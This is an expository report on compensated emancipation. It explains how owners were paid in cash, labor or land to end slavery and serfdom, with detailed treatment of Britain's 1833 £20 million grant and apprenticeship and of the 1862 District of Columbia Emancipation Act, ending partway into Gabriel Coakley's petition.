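# Compensated emancipation and the cost of buying out owners of exploited labor

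## Ways of paying owners to end slavery or serfdom

Compensated emancipation ends slavery or serfdom by a law that also gives owners something of value for their loss. "Owner" here means a person whom the law of the time treated as entitled to someone else's labor. In the Americas, emancipation began in 1777, when Vermont freed about twenty people, and ended in 1888, when Brazil became the last country there to abolish slavery. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, counts about thirty national emancipations between those dates, which together freed more than 7.5 million people.

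Eastern Europe ended serfdom, which bound peasants by law to a lord's land and service, in a similar way. Dal Lago, in *Emancipation from Slavery and Serfdom, and Land Rights*, compares the two regions and finds that governments decreed the end of unfree labor nearly everywhere, with the exception of Haiti, where a revolution ended slavery. Those governments mostly protected owners by compensating them for lost capital and keeping the freed people in some transitional form of forced labor. The freed people got almost nothing. Van den Berg (2025), in *Slavery and Financial Compensation in Great Britain, France, the United States*, traces nineteenth-century proposals to pay freed people in those three countries and the Netherlands, none of which produced a lasting award.

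### What owners received, and from whom

Owners received compensation in four forms: cash, further forced labor, land, and money collected from the freed people. Beauvois lists only the first three because she classifies compensation by what the owner received, and notes separately that the government, the enslaved people, or both might pay. This report lists the fourth separately because it made the people the law was supposed to free pay the full amount.

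Britain, France, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands all paid owners in cash, and owners in Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia also received cash. Taxpayers nominally bore the cost. But according to Lauret, in *Dutch Politics and Slavery in the Nineteenth Century*, the Dutch treasury could afford to pay slave owners in the Caribbean because it had a surplus from forced labor in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). Under the Cultivation System, villagers there had to grow set quantities of crops and deliver them to the government at low fixed prices.

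Governments could also compensate owners with the labor of the freed people, who then supplied all of the compensation, and none of it appeared in a state budget. The law declared people free but required them to keep working for their former masters, for little or no pay, for a fixed number of years. This was called "apprenticeship" in the British colonies. Adults served such terms in the British, Danish and Spanish colonies and in Suriname. In the northern United States and much of Latin America, the law required this labor of children, whom it freed only when they reached a set age.

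Owners received land less often. In Puerto Rico, they received money for the first three people they freed and land for any others. Those who owned more than three people there received cash, land and forced labor. Some Latin American governments also gave land to owners whose slaves had enrolled in the army. In these cases, the public gave up the land.

Some schemes took the money from the freed people themselves, as in Haiti from 1825 and Russia after 1861. Other governments proposed this and then dropped it. In 1843 a French commission under Victor de Broglie considered a scheme in which enslaved people would buy their own freedom with spare-time earnings. In 1855 a Dutch state commission recommended that the freed repay the state for their emancipation as far as they could, and a Dutch bill of 1857 would have kept them under state supervision until they had repaid what their owners had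 received. Van den Berg reports that most members of the lower house objected because, if slavery was an unlawful condition, it was absurd to charge the slave for getting out of it. The final act dropped the repayment clause but kept freed people in Suriname under supervision for up to ten years and required them to sign labor contracts, so restricted labor replaced part of the payment the bill would have taken from them.

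### Why a person had a market price

Buyers paid for an enslaved person because they expected to profit from the person's work in later years. Market value is the price at which an owner could have sold, and it tends toward the present value of those profits, meaning what the future sums are worth today after discounting at some interest rate. If Y₁ is the value of the first year's work minus the cost of food, clothing, housing and supervision, Y₂ the same for the second year, and so on for n years, then at interest rate r the price is

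V = Y₁/(1 + r) + Y₂/(1 + r)² + … + Yₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, a worker's forced labor brings the owner a net £10 a year for ten years, and the interest rate is 6 percent. The first year's £10 is worth £9.43 today, the tenth year's is worth £5.58, and all ten together are worth £73.60. A buyer who paid more than that would earn more by lending the money at 6 percent.

Abolition brought that price to zero but did not change the person's ability to work. The £10 a year could still exist, but it now belonged to the worker, who might take it as wages or might prefer shorter hours or a plot of land. The owner's loss was therefore largely a transfer to the worker rather than a loss to the country. But planters and their lenders lost an asset from their books, which is partly why governments worried about planters' solvency. Van den Berg notes that Dutch ministers believed Suriname's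 agriculture could survive only with compensation, and that many in France and Britain thought the same about their own colonies.

The formula can also be used to price forced labor. In the example, four more years of work at the same net £10 a year are worth £34.65 to the owner, or 47 percent of the market value. If a law grants the owner those four years, the treasury would need to add only £38.95 in cash to compensate the owner in full.

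Actual awards roughly followed expected profits. The Dutch paid 300 guilders per enslaved person in Suriname, 200 on Curaçao and most of the other islands, and 100 on Saint Martin. Lauret attributes these differences to the market value of what each colony produced. Owners in Suriname got only 60 guilders for a person who had already acquired a right to release.

But awards often fell short of market value. France paid considerably less than the freed people would have sold for. *When Cape Slavery Ended* (2020), which compares valuations with cash payments in Britain's Cape Colony in southern Africa, describes the outcome as expropriation with partial compensation. The Dutch act called its payment *tegemoetkoming* (compensation) rather than *schadeloosstelling* (full indemnification), and Van den Berg points out that the weaker word justified a smaller amount. It also let members of parliament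 vote for the payment without conceding that one person could own another.

### When a buyout is possible

A buyout pays those who profit from a practice to end it. It can work when the reform is worth more to its supporters than the practice is worth to the owners. Suppose a colony holds 1,000 enslaved people, valued at the price worked out above, so that the owners stand to lose £73,600, and supporters of abolition would give up to £100,000 to end slavery there. Any payment between the two figures leaves both owners and supporters better off than if slavery continued. If the supporters would give only £50,000, no voluntary bargain is possible, and slavery either continues or ends by force or by a vote that overrides the owners.

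Enslaved people had the most to gain from abolition but almost nothing to pay for it with, because the law gave the product of their work to someone else. In practice, then, a legislature that asked what abolition was worth was asking what free taxpayers would pay for it. The market price of enslaved people can also understate the compensation owners want. According to Van den Berg, owners in the American South rejected plans modeled on Britain's because they believed these would end their way of life. The market price of a field hand did not include that loss.

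The price also depends on expectations about abolition. If people expect a 5 percent chance each year that the state will free everyone without compensation, the price of the person in the earlier example falls from £73.60 to about £57.50. A credible threat of abolition without compensation therefore makes a buyout cheaper, but a firm promise of full compensation removes that discount.

Owners can also exploit a buyout in two ways. A holdout is an owner who refuses a fair offer in the hope of a better one. The last planter in a colony where the state has bought out all the others can ask for several times the market price. Moral hazard is the incentive to expand a practice when one expects to be paid to stop it. A planter who expects 300 guilders for each person he holds has a reason to buy another for 250. The usual remedy for moral hazard is a cut-off date, after which owners receive no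 compensation for people they acquire. A law passed in July that pays only for people the owner already held on 1 January removes the profit from buying more people between those dates.

Abolition laws bound every owner at once, so no single owner could hold out. This moved the bargaining into parliament, where owners could stall as a group. In the Netherlands, Lauret writes, owners kept disputing the need for abolition as long as the government refused to recognize their claim to compensation, and the deadlock lasted until 1852.

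### The abolitions compared

The table draws on two that Beauvois compiled, one of populations and one of terms. The population figures are for the year nearest to abolition that she could find, so they only approximate the number of people each law freed. Where freed people served a different term of forced labor from the one the law set, the actual term is in brackets.

| Place | Abolition | Enslaved people (thousands) | Cash to owners (£ million) | Forced labor after the law |
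|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern United States | 1777–1804 | 40.4 | none | children, to age 18–28 |
| Saint-Domingue (Haiti) | 1793–94 | 465.4 | 3.6, from Haiti itself, under later agreements | none |
| Continental Spanish America | 1811–69 | 225.0 | no total known | children, to age 14–25 |
| British colonies | 1834 | 666.7 | 20.0 | 4–6 years (4) |
| Swedish colony | 1846 | 0.5 | 0.01 | none |
| Danish colonies | 1847 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 12 years (1) |
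| French colonies | 1848 | 214.1 | 5.0 | none |
| District of Columbia | 1862 | not given | 0.2 | none |
| Dutch colonies | 1863 | 61.2 | 1.0 | 10 years, Suriname only |
| Southern United States | 1865 | 3,954.1 | none | none |
| Puerto Rico | 1873 | 412.3, with Cuba | 1.4 | 3 years |
| Cuba | 1880 | see Puerto Rico | none | 8 years (6) |
| Brazil | 1871–88 | 1,510.8 | none | children, to age 21 |

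Dividing the cash paid by the number of people counted often gives a misleading figure per person. The British count covers only the Caribbean, but the £20 million also went to owners at the Cape. The Dutch count dates from the early 1830s, three decades before the payment.

France came closest to sharing the money with freed people. The revolutionary government of 1848 freed everyone at once, with no apprenticeship, and left the amount of compensation to the National Assembly. The commission that drafted the decree, under the abolitionist Victor Schœlcher, wanted any payment to benefit the colonies as a whole. In August 1848 the government proposed 90 million francs and reserved two-thirds of it for the wages of freed people. The government removed those articles the following January, and the law of 30 April 1849 paid only the owners. Sources differ on how much they received. Van den Berg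 gives 12 million francs, whereas Beauvois's £5 million converts to about 126 million. The gap probably comes from the form of payment. If France gave 6 million in cash and 6 million a year in perpetual annuities, the face amounts add up to 12 million, but at 5 percent the annuities have a present value of 120 million, for a total of 126 million.

In the Danish colonies, now the US Virgin Islands, the government combined a small cash payment, about £7 per enslaved person, with a planned twelve-year transition that lasted one year. Sweden abolished slavery on a single island, Saint-Barthélemy, where owners received £10,000 for slightly more than 500 enslaved people, or a little under £20 per person.

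Lauret puts Dutch compensation at 9,864,360 guilders, over a third of the national budget for 1863. At 300 guilders a person, that would cover almost 32,900 people, close to the roughly 33,000 who came under state supervision in Suriname, so the figure appears to be for Suriname alone. Beauvois's figure of £1.0 million, about 12 million guilders, would then include the Dutch Caribbean islands. The act took a long time to pass, with parliament receiving six emancipation proposals from four ministers between 1855 and 1862.

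There is less evidence for continental Spanish America. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, Colombia, Ecuador, Argentina, Venezuela and Peru abolished slavery with compensation in the 1850s, and Uruguay's 1842 law also offered it. Beauvois confirms that some countries in the region made cash payments but gives no total, so it is unclear how much owners there collected.

Brazil and the United States, except in Washington, D.C., paid owners no cash at final abolition. Brazilian owners had at least received years of labor from children born after the law of 1871, while Southern owners lost all the people they enslaved at once, after losing a war. Most governments compensated owners in some form, but cash payments covered only a minority of the people in the table, since Brazil and the American South together held about 72 percent of them on Beauvois's population figures.

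## Britain, 1833: £20 million and four years of apprenticeship

As compensation, Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of August 1833 gave slave owners in nineteen colonies £20 million of public money and let them keep most of the working time of the people it nominally freed. The freed people received no compensation. The Act covered more than 800,000 people, more than any earlier abolition, and no other government paid slave owners nearly as much cash.

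The £20 million grant equaled about 40 percent of the British government's 1833 spending of £48.8 million, and roughly one-twentieth of a year's national product. Its value in today's money depends on how it is adjusted. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) puts it at £2.4 billion after adjusting for prices, about £17 billion for income growth, and over £100 billion for growth in the economy per person.

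### From a £15 million loan to a £20 million grant

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but not slavery itself, and from 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton led a campaign in the Commons that sought only gradual emancipation. Abolition became a real prospect after Earl Grey's Whig government took office in November 1830. Around 60,000 enslaved people rose in revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32. In the 1832 election, more than 200 candidates won seats after pledging immediate abolition, according to Baker's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*. Planters also lost many of their allies in the Commons in that election, because parliamentary reform had removed most of the tiny "rotten boroughs" those allies had represented.

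The owners' lobby, known as the West India Interest, was weak in Parliament when the terms were set. Its strength lay in the Caribbean, where planters dominated the colonial assemblies that would have to put any new system into practice. According to the University of Sussex's *Compensation and Dividends* (2019), even the most ardent antislavery campaigners conceded payment because they needed the planters' compliance. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, made the same argument to the Commons in June 1833. He said that without the owners' consent the plan would be easy to put on paper and hard to carry out, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

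In May Stanley had proposed to lend the owners £15 million. According to Hansard, he based the figure on returns the owners had given to the Board of Trade, which implied a net profit on sugar of £1.2 million a year. He added up to £300,000 for rum and coffee. The loan was ten times the £1.5 million total, a price at which a buyer of the plantations would earn 10 percent a year.

In exchange, every enslaved adult would become an apprentice for twelve years and work three-quarters of a ten-hour day for the master in return for food, clothing and lodging. If the apprentice wished, the master would also have to hire them for the remaining quarter, at a wage based on the price the master had set for their freedom. A full year of this extra work would earn one-twelfth of that price, so an apprentice valued at £60 would earn £5 a year and the whole £60 after twelve years. Stanley meant this rule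 to keep masters honest, because a master who set a high price had to pay high wages, and one who set a low price let the apprentice buy freedom early for less.

Stanley thought it unjust to make the planters repay the loan. That left British taxpayers or the apprentices to repay it, and he leaned toward taking at least part of the money from the apprentices' wages, reasoning that this would teach them thrift. Lord Howick, who had resigned as Stanley's under-secretary, attacked the plan at once. He defined slavery as working from fear for someone else's benefit, and argued that a person who could neither choose his master nor refuse the contract was still enslaved. The planters objected too. The Spectator reported that a City of London petition against the plan had 1,800 signatures, mostly from bankers, merchants and West India proprietors.

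On 30 May Stanley made concessions to both sides, announcing that apprentices would keep their wages and that the public would pay the interest on the loan, £600,000 a year, through an extra duty on sugar. The Spectator doubted that anyone in England expected any of the £15 million loan to be repaid, and asked why ministers did not call it compensation. Within two weeks they did, replacing the loan with a grant of £20 million, which the Commons approved by 304 votes to 56, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* of 15 June reported.

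Members had little evidence for any particular sum. In the Hansard report of the debate on 11 June, George Pryme calculated that £17 million would be full compensation, while Lord Sandon wanted £25 million. Sandon reasoned that taking away a quarter of the labor would cut exports of £10 million a year by £2.5 million, whereas £20 million invested at 5 percent would bring the owners only £1 million a year. He treated lost sales as lost profit. John Jervis, who opposed the grant, replied that even a loss of £1.5 million a year would last only twelve years, while the £1 million would continue forever. At 5 percent, twelve years of such losses have a present value of about £13.3 million. However, Jervis assumed that free labor would be at least as profitable as forced labor after the twelve years. Major Beauclerk made the most practical suggestion, to wait a year or more, measure the planters'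 actual losses and pay those.

By late July public pressure had forced the government to cut the apprenticeship by five years, and Stanley cited the owners' loss to defend the £20 million when Sir Eardley Wilmot moved to return to £15 million. According to Hansard, Wilmot told the House that in one parish near Coventry a thousand people in ribbon weavers' families lived on an average of less than 2½ pence a day. Stanley replied that the government had assumed an average value of £37 10s per enslaved person, and that actual sales supported this figure. Prices had averaged £38 in Barbados, £66 15s in Trinidad and £93 in Demerara (now part of Guyana).

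Buxton supported the grant because he wanted to avoid a revolt. He thought £20 million was far more than the enslaved people would sell for, and said the government could buy emancipation for a quarter of the price if it waited a year. But he expected a revolt in the meantime, which would cost more than £20 million to fight and would set British troops against people asserting their natural rights. Many abolitionists outside Parliament opposed paying owners at all. The threat of uncompensated abolition was of limited use in bringing down the price because it came from the enslaved people themselves, who would have borne most of the violence while the government waited.

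The government made the money conditional. Lord Althorp, the chancellor of the exchequer, promised that the Treasury would pay nothing until the measure was in force, and Stanley warned that Jamaica would forfeit its share if it refused to cooperate. Barbados and the Virgin Islands were slow to ratify the Act, and slave owners there were paid later than those in Jamaica.

### How the commissioners divided the money

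In section 45 of the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, Parliament told a body of commissioners how to split the £20 million among the nineteen colonies. For each colony they took the number of enslaved people, N, from the latest returns to the slave registry in London. They then worked out P, the average price at which people had sold there over the eight years to 31 December 1830, leaving out sales with special conditions that might have affected the price. N × P was the colony's total valuation, and each colony received a share of the fund in proportion to it:

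Colony's share = £20 million × (N × P) ÷ (the sum of N × P over all nineteen colonies)

Mauritius, for example, had 68,613 enslaved people valued at an average of £69 14s 3d, or about £4.78 million in total. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), a Bank of England working paper, gives the colony's share of the fund as £2,112,632. That is £30.79 a person, or 44 percent of the valuation. The Cape of Good Hope had a valuation of £73 9s 11d a person and received £32.46, again 44 percent. The percentage is the same in every colony because the formula divided a fixed sum in proportion to value. It implies that the commissioners valued all the enslaved people in the nineteen colonies at about £45.3 million.

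Parliament had voted the £20 million before anyone had done this valuation. At Stanley's average of £37 10s, 800,000 people would have been valued at £30 million, and the grant would have covered two-thirds of that. The commissioners' figures averaged more than £50 a person, so the grant covered less than half of the total.

Owners in Barbados received £1,734,353 for 82,807 people, or £20.94 a person, much less than owners in Mauritius. Anson and Bennett attribute such gaps to the land: planters in newer colonies such as Mauritius, Trinidad and British Guiana made more from each worker, while the soil of Barbados and Jamaica was wearing out. The formula therefore paid the most to owners who profited most from each person they forced to work. The £165,143 that the paper lists for the Virgin Islands is the colony's full valuation, 5,192 people at just under £32 each. At 44 percent of that,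 the award would be about £73,000, or £14 a person, which fits the roughly £77,000 that the government's account held beyond the sums for Mauritius and the Cape.

The rules dealt well with moral hazard. Prices counted only up to 1830, so owners could not raise their awards by trading among themselves at inflated prices once they expected compensation. The registry made it hard to invent claims. Because the total was fixed, an owner who exaggerated took money from other owners, not the Treasury. The 1830 cutoff also helped owners by excluding the years of the Jamaican revolt and the 1832 election, when buyers had the most reason to fear abolition without payment.

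### Classes of labor and rival claims

The commissioners also had to divide each colony's share among its slave owners. Under section 47 (Irish Statute Book), they sorted enslaved people into classes, set an average value for each class and drew up rules for distributing the money. Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation* lists the main groups. "Praedial" workers farmed or made colonial produce such as sugar. They were "attached" if they worked on their owner's land and "unattached" if they worked on someone else's. Other workers, including domestic servants and many town workers, were non-praedial. Children under six and people too old or ill to work had separate categories.

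Owners received an average amount for each enslaved person, not the price that person would have sold for. They received the same award for any two field workers in the same class and colony, even if one would have sold for twice as much as the other.

Deciding who counted as the owner took longer. Families had mortgaged enslaved people, left them in wills and used their labor to secure annuities for widows and daughters. Section 47 covered creditors, legatees and annuitants as well as owners, and required the commissioners to follow each colony's law and to protect married women, children and others who could not legally act for themselves. An heir could therefore end up with nothing. In *The Price of Emancipation*, Draper describes how the grandson of Sir William Young, a former governor of Tobago who had owned five West Indian estates, pursued the compensation for those estates but lost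 it to mortgagees and others with prior claims.

The commissioners paid uncontested claims directly and sent disputed ones to separate accounts until they or a court had decided them. For Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands, Anson and Bennett find that £502,528, about 15 percent of those colonies' total, passed through the account for litigated claims. Payments from that account peaked in 1838, a year later than the other payments.

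Some owners complained that their awards would not clear the mortgages on their estates or cover the future cost of wages, according to The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*. When John Colquhoun, who acted for the colonial legislatures, tried to have the rules changed, Stanley and his deputy referred him to the Privy Council's appeals process. Because creditors had a claim on the award, an owner with a large mortgage might receive no cash, even though the payment had reduced his debts.

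### Who collected the money

The government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and used it to pay owners in Jamaica, British Guiana and most other colonies in cash from August 1835. It paid the other £5 million in government bonds, issuing additional 3.5% Reduced Annuities directly to owners in Barbados, Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands.

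Someone had to appear in London to collect an award, first at the National Debt Office for a certificate and then at the Bank of England for the money. Most owners lived thousands of miles away, so they gave an agent power of attorney. Anson and Bennett transcribed about 13,500 transactions in the accounts that held £3.4 million of the bonds. In a sample of 219 awards from the Virgin Islands, the owners collected only 10 in person. Seven agents handled more than half of the £3.4 million, and most of the big agents were partners in London banks and merchant houses that already traded with the colonies. One of the seven, Sir John Rae Reid, was deputy governor and later governor of the Bank of England during these years. His firm also owned 1,229 people in the Virgin Islands, for whom it received about £17,894.

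Agents usually charged 2 to 5 percent. Some instead bought the claim at a discount, giving the owner immediate cash and keeping the award. Henry David Blyth collected 1,302 awards worth £336,898, and his firm reportedly earned £25,000 from them, or about 7 percent.

The agents and owners soon sold the bonds. Of the 141 people who collected bonds from the main account in August 1837, its busiest month, all but one had sold them by 1840, most within a couple of days. Anson and Bennett suggest that owners wanted cash to pay creditors and to bring in indentured workers, who were bound by contract to work for a fixed term. By 1844, almost none of the £3.4 million was still in the form in which the government had paid it.

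In 1838 Parliament published a list of more than 40,000 awards totaling £18.67 million, about 93 percent of the fund. Draper used the commission's records to study recipients living in Britain and found that slave ownership had spread well beyond a few big merchants in London, Liverpool and Bristol. Parts of the rural gentry owned enslaved people on a large scale or depended on income from them, and small holdings, often inherited, were common in fashionable towns. His research led to the Legacies of British Slave-Ownership project at University College London, whose database lets the public look up individual claims.

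The rates also varied widely in the awards he describes. John Beckles Hyndman, an English barrister, received over £41,500 for 791 people on two plantations in British Guiana, about £52 each. Lord Rolle received £4,333 for 337 people in the Bahamas, about £13 each.

The published list of compensation recipients is a poor guide to who benefited. In 2006 a speaker told the Church of England's General Synod that Henry Phillpotts, a nineteenth-century bishop of Exeter, had been a slave owner. Draper found that Phillpotts was on the list because he was a trustee and executor of the Earl of Dudley's will, so the compensation he collected belonged to the earl's estate.

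### What "paid off in 2015" means

In February 2018 the Treasury tweeted that Britain had borrowed so much to abolish slavery that it did not finish repaying the debt until 2015. Shepherd and Reid, in an article for the Caribbean Community's reparations campaign, cite the tweet as evidence that the government had only just finished paying for the enslavers' compensation. The claim is partly true, but readers can easily read too much into it.

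Section 24 of the Act, in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Treasury to borrow by selling redeemable perpetual annuities. These are bonds with no repayment date, on which the government pays interest until it chooses to repay the principal. Hansard records that in August 1833 Althorp moved to merge any new annuities sold for this purpose with existing ones of the same kind. From then on, a bondholder could not tell whether the money had gone to slave owners or to an earlier war.

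In 1927 the government folded what remained of the abolition debt into a new bond, which it could not redeem before 1957 and finally redeemed in 2015. According to Full Fact, investors could choose repayment instead of the new bond, and the Treasury has no record of how many did so or how much of the original borrowing was left by 1927. Taxpayers may well have paid interest on some of this debt until 2015, but nobody knows whether it was most of the £20 million or a small remnant. The government had finished paying awards by the mid-1840s, and by then the recipients of its bonds had sold almost all of them to other investors, so owners' families did not go on receiving compensation into the twenty-first century.

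### Apprenticeship as payment in labor

Slavery formally ended on 1 August 1834 in the Caribbean, on 1 December in the Cape and on 1 February 1835 in Mauritius. Children under six became free at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice" of their former owner, for six years if they did field work and four if they did not.

According to King's Collections' *Emancipation*, apprentices worked without pay for three-quarters of the working week and could earn wages in the rest. Stanley originally proposed seven and a half hours a day, or 45 hours over a six-day week, and the Act kept 45 hours as the limit for field workers. In return the owner had to supply food, clothing, lodging and medicine, or else land and time for apprentices to grow their own food.

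Owners lost the right to punish apprentices. The British government sent and paid special magistrates, who were supposed to have no ties to the planters, to settle disputes and enforce the labor. These magistrates could still order apprentices flogged. When Sir Robert Peel, a future prime minister, asked in May 1833 whether apprentices who broke their contracts would face corporal punishment, Stanley said they certainly would.

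An apprentice could also buy out the remaining years at any time, even if the owner objected, by paying their appraised value. The owner then collected twice for the same person, once from the government for the loss of a slave and once from the apprentice for the rest of the term. The right to buy freedom still helped apprentices who could save enough, since nearly every colony had previously let owners refuse such offers.

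Antigua skipped apprenticeship. Its legislature freed all enslaved people on 1 August 1834, and their owners still received their share of the £20 million. The owners' losses were limited because planters held almost all the usable land on the island, so most freed people had to work for them anyway, and because employers who paid wages no longer had to feed people who were too young, old or ill to work.

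Elsewhere the system satisfied nobody. Howick had predicted that compulsion would teach people nothing about working for wages, and that assemblies of planters would write the local rules in the planters' favor. In Britain, abolitionists led by the Quaker merchant Joseph Sturge, who had toured the islands, published accounts of floggings and of apprentices sentenced to the treadmill, and petitioned Parliament to end the system early. Domestic servants' four-year terms were due to expire in August 1838, but field workers had two more years to serve. Faced with releasing one group while holding the other, colonial governments gave up the remaining time one after another, and apprenticeship ended across the British West Indies on 1 August 1838. Owners received no further payment for the two years they lost.

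### How much owners recovered

Owners as a group recovered 44 percent of the commissioners' valuation in cash. The value of the apprentices' labor is harder to estimate because it depends on how long people would otherwise have worked and on what their upkeep cost.

The same hypothetical worker, worth £73.60, almost exactly the official valuation at the Cape, brings the owner a net £10 a year for ten years. Howick told the Commons that a Jamaican planter's supplies for each enslaved person cost at most about 45 shillings a year. If upkeep is therefore put at £2 10s, the worker produces £12 10s a year before upkeep. An apprentice produces three-quarters of that for the owner, about £9 8s, but costs as much to keep, so the owner's profit falls from £10 to just under £6 18s. Four years of this profit have a present value of £23.80, or 32 percent of the worker's market value, and six years are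 worth 46 percent.

| Return to the owner, as a share of market value | Worker with 10 years of labor left | Worker with 20 years of labor left |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 44% | 44% |
| Four years of apprenticeship | 32% | 21% |
| Total, as it turned out | 76% | 65% |
| Total, if field workers had served all six years | 90% | 74% |

On these assumptions, owners recovered about two-thirds to three-quarters of market value, and the campaign of 1838 cost them roughly another tenth. Freed people's unpaid work provided between a third and two-fifths of what the owners recovered.

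Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. If one counts the apprentice's whole working week, as though nothing had changed in 1834, four years are worth 47 percent to the owner with a ten-year worker, and the total rises to 91 percent. The baseline price matters even more. If fear of abolition had already cut market prices by a third by 1833, the cash alone would cover 66 percent of the price at which owners could have sold, and cash plus four years of labor would exceed it. Buxton was using that lower price when he called the grant too generous, while owners who had bought or borrowed at 1820s prices judged it by what they had lost.

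The average also hides differences between owners. In *When Cape Slavery Ended*, Ekama, Fourie and colleagues matched 37,411 valuations of individual people, nearly everyone enslaved in the colony, to the compensation claims. They found that the money was unevenly allocated and argue that this affected who held capital in the Cape afterward. They also found that appraisers put lower values on people from Southeast Asia than on people born in the Cape, contrary to earlier research. The study is better evidence of how individual owners fared than any calculation from colony averages, but it covers a colony of small farms and vineyards and offers little evidence about sugar plantations.

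### Sugar after 1838

Planters had warned that freed people would abandon the cane fields. Whether they did depended largely on whether they could get land of their own. Sugar output fell by roughly half within a decade in Jamaica, where freed people could find plots in the hills, but held up or grew in Barbados and Antigua, where they could not. Planters in Trinidad, British Guiana and Mauritius brought in indentured workers, many of them from India, and some used compensation money to do so.

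The fall in output is a poor measure of the cost of abolition. Stanley had told the Commons in 1833 that he was not sure he would regret a smaller crop, because the colonies were already sending Britain far more sugar than it consumed. He also cited figures from Demerara, where sugar production had risen by almost a quarter over the previous nine years while the enslaved population fell from 72,722 to 67,741, a decline he blamed on overwork. Jamaica produced less sugar after 1838 partly because freed people chose not to do some of the work they had been forced to do. From 1846 planters also had to compete with foreign sugar, some of it still grown by enslaved people, as Parliament removed the tariff that had protected the colonies.

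## Washington, D.C., and the border states, 1862

The United States abolished slavery with cash compensation only in its capital. In April 1862, a year into the Civil War, Congress immediately freed everyone enslaved in the District of Columbia and paid loyal owners an average of about $300 for each person freed. That spring and summer, President Abraham Lincoln offered similar terms to the border states, the slave states that had stayed in the Union. Their congressmen refused, and by the end of 1865 slavery had ended there too, without payment to owners.

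Congress governed the District directly, so it could abolish slavery there without any state's consent. The District also had few owners. The enslaved share of Washington's residents fell from 12 percent in 1830 to 3 percent in 1860, according to Civil War Washington's *Emancipation in the District of Columbia*, and fifty owners held a quarter of the people still enslaved. As a congressman in January 1849, Lincoln drafted a plan for voluntary, gradual and compensated emancipation in the District but withdrew it for lack of support. Secession later removed most Southern members from Congress, and with them most of the votes against abolition.

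Henry Wilson, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, introduced the bill in December 1861. He included payment to owners to win over conservative Republicans and members from the border states. Samuel Pomeroy of Kansas thought Congress should pay the enslaved people instead, since the government had tolerated and even abetted the system that harmed them. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts likened the payment to a ransom, unjust but necessary to get a majority. The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 14 and the House by 92 to 38, and Lincoln signed it on 16 April 1862.

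### How the Act worked

The U.S. Congress freed everyone enslaved in the District as soon as the Act passed, with no apprenticeship. Payment came later, and an owner whose claim failed could not get the person back.

Owners had 90 days to petition for compensation. They had to describe each enslaved person, explain how they had acquired them, and state any facts affecting their value. They also had to swear allegiance to the United States and declare that they had neither fought against it nor helped the rebellion. Their oath did not count as evidence for the rest of the petition, so they needed documents and witnesses. Congress refused payment for anyone brought into the District after the Act passed. It also refused claims transferred by anyone who had aided the rebellion, which stopped Confederates from selling their claims to loyal friends.

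The president, with the Senate's consent, appointed three commissioners, who had nine months to decide which claims were valid and what each was worth. Their awards could average no more than $300 for each person shown to have been lawfully held, so an owner could receive more than $300 for one person if the awards for others were lower. Congress appropriated up to $1 million for the process.

The Act also set aside $100,000 to help Black residents of the District, newly freed or already free, move to Haiti, Liberia or another country, with up to $100 for each person. It offered no money to freed people who stayed.

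### Setting a price in a collapsed market

The commissioners had no current prices to work from, because Congress had banned the slave trade in the District in 1850 and the war had since cut off Southern buyers. They hired Bernard Campbell, a Baltimore slave dealer who had not bought anyone since May 1861, and asked him to value people at prewar prices. Freed people had to come to City Hall, where Campbell asked about their age, health and work and sometimes inspected their teeth.

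*I Held George Washington's Horse*, Mitchell's article based on the commission's Treasury records, gives the total valuation as $2,074,000. About $905,000 was available for owners, so the commissioners paid every owner 43.8 percent of the valuation. Owners received $700.80 for a person valued at $1,600 and $10.95 for a two-month-old baby valued at $25. The similarity to Britain's 44 percent is a coincidence, since Congress and Parliament had each limited the money before the valuations.

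The commissioners returned $79,831.92 of the $1 million to the Treasury, so the $300 cap limited the awards more than the appropriation did. Payments averaged about $303 for each person paid for. The average falls under the cap if the commissioners also counted the 111 people whom they judged too young, old or ill to have a price and paid nothing for.

Owners filed 966 petitions covering about 3,100 people. The commissioners approved 930 petitions wholly or in part, for 2,989 people, according to the US National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. Civil War Washington gives a count of 2,981. The largest award, $17,771.85, went to George Washington Young, who had held 69 people.

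Owners usually received much less than they asked for. Civil War Washington's *Mining the Compensated Emancipation Petitions* describes a butcher, Charles Homiller, who asked $8,350 for twelve people and received $3,263. But no one would have paid owners' asking prices in 1862. Mitchell found a Georgetown merchant who had bought a thirteen-year-old girl for $225 in November 1861. The commissioners valued her at $900, and he received 43.8 percent of that, about $394, which was 75 percent more than he had paid.

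The 1860 price standard therefore gave owners back part of what the war had already cost them. It also gave speculators a reason to buy enslaved people at wartime prices and move them into the District, because the cut-off date for bringing people in was the day the Act passed, four months after Wilson introduced his bill. There is no sign that many did, perhaps because nobody could be sure the bill would pass.

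Owners who had lived on the wages of enslaved people they hired out did less well. Margaret Barber, a widow who held 34 people in slavery, had earned $1,440 a year by hiring some of them out. She put $9,500 of compensation into government bonds, which at 6 percent would have paid her $570 a year, though she no longer had to feed and house the workers.

The commissioners were generous about which claims qualified. They paid owners for people who had run away up to two years before the Act, whom the owners might never have recovered. They rejected owners as disloyal only for overt acts in aid of the rebellion, not for sympathy with the South. Lucinda Matthews of Georgetown had two sons in the Confederate army, and a neighbor reported that she favored their side. After testifying that she had opposed their leaving, she received the full award of $3,143.33.

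### Gabriel Coakley's petition

One of the petitioners, Gabriel Coakley, was a Black man claiming payment for his own family. *Petition of Gabriel Coakley, 20 May 1862* lists his wife Mary, their six children (aged one and a half to eleven), and Ann Coakley, who may have been his sister. He valued the eight of them at $3,300 in total.

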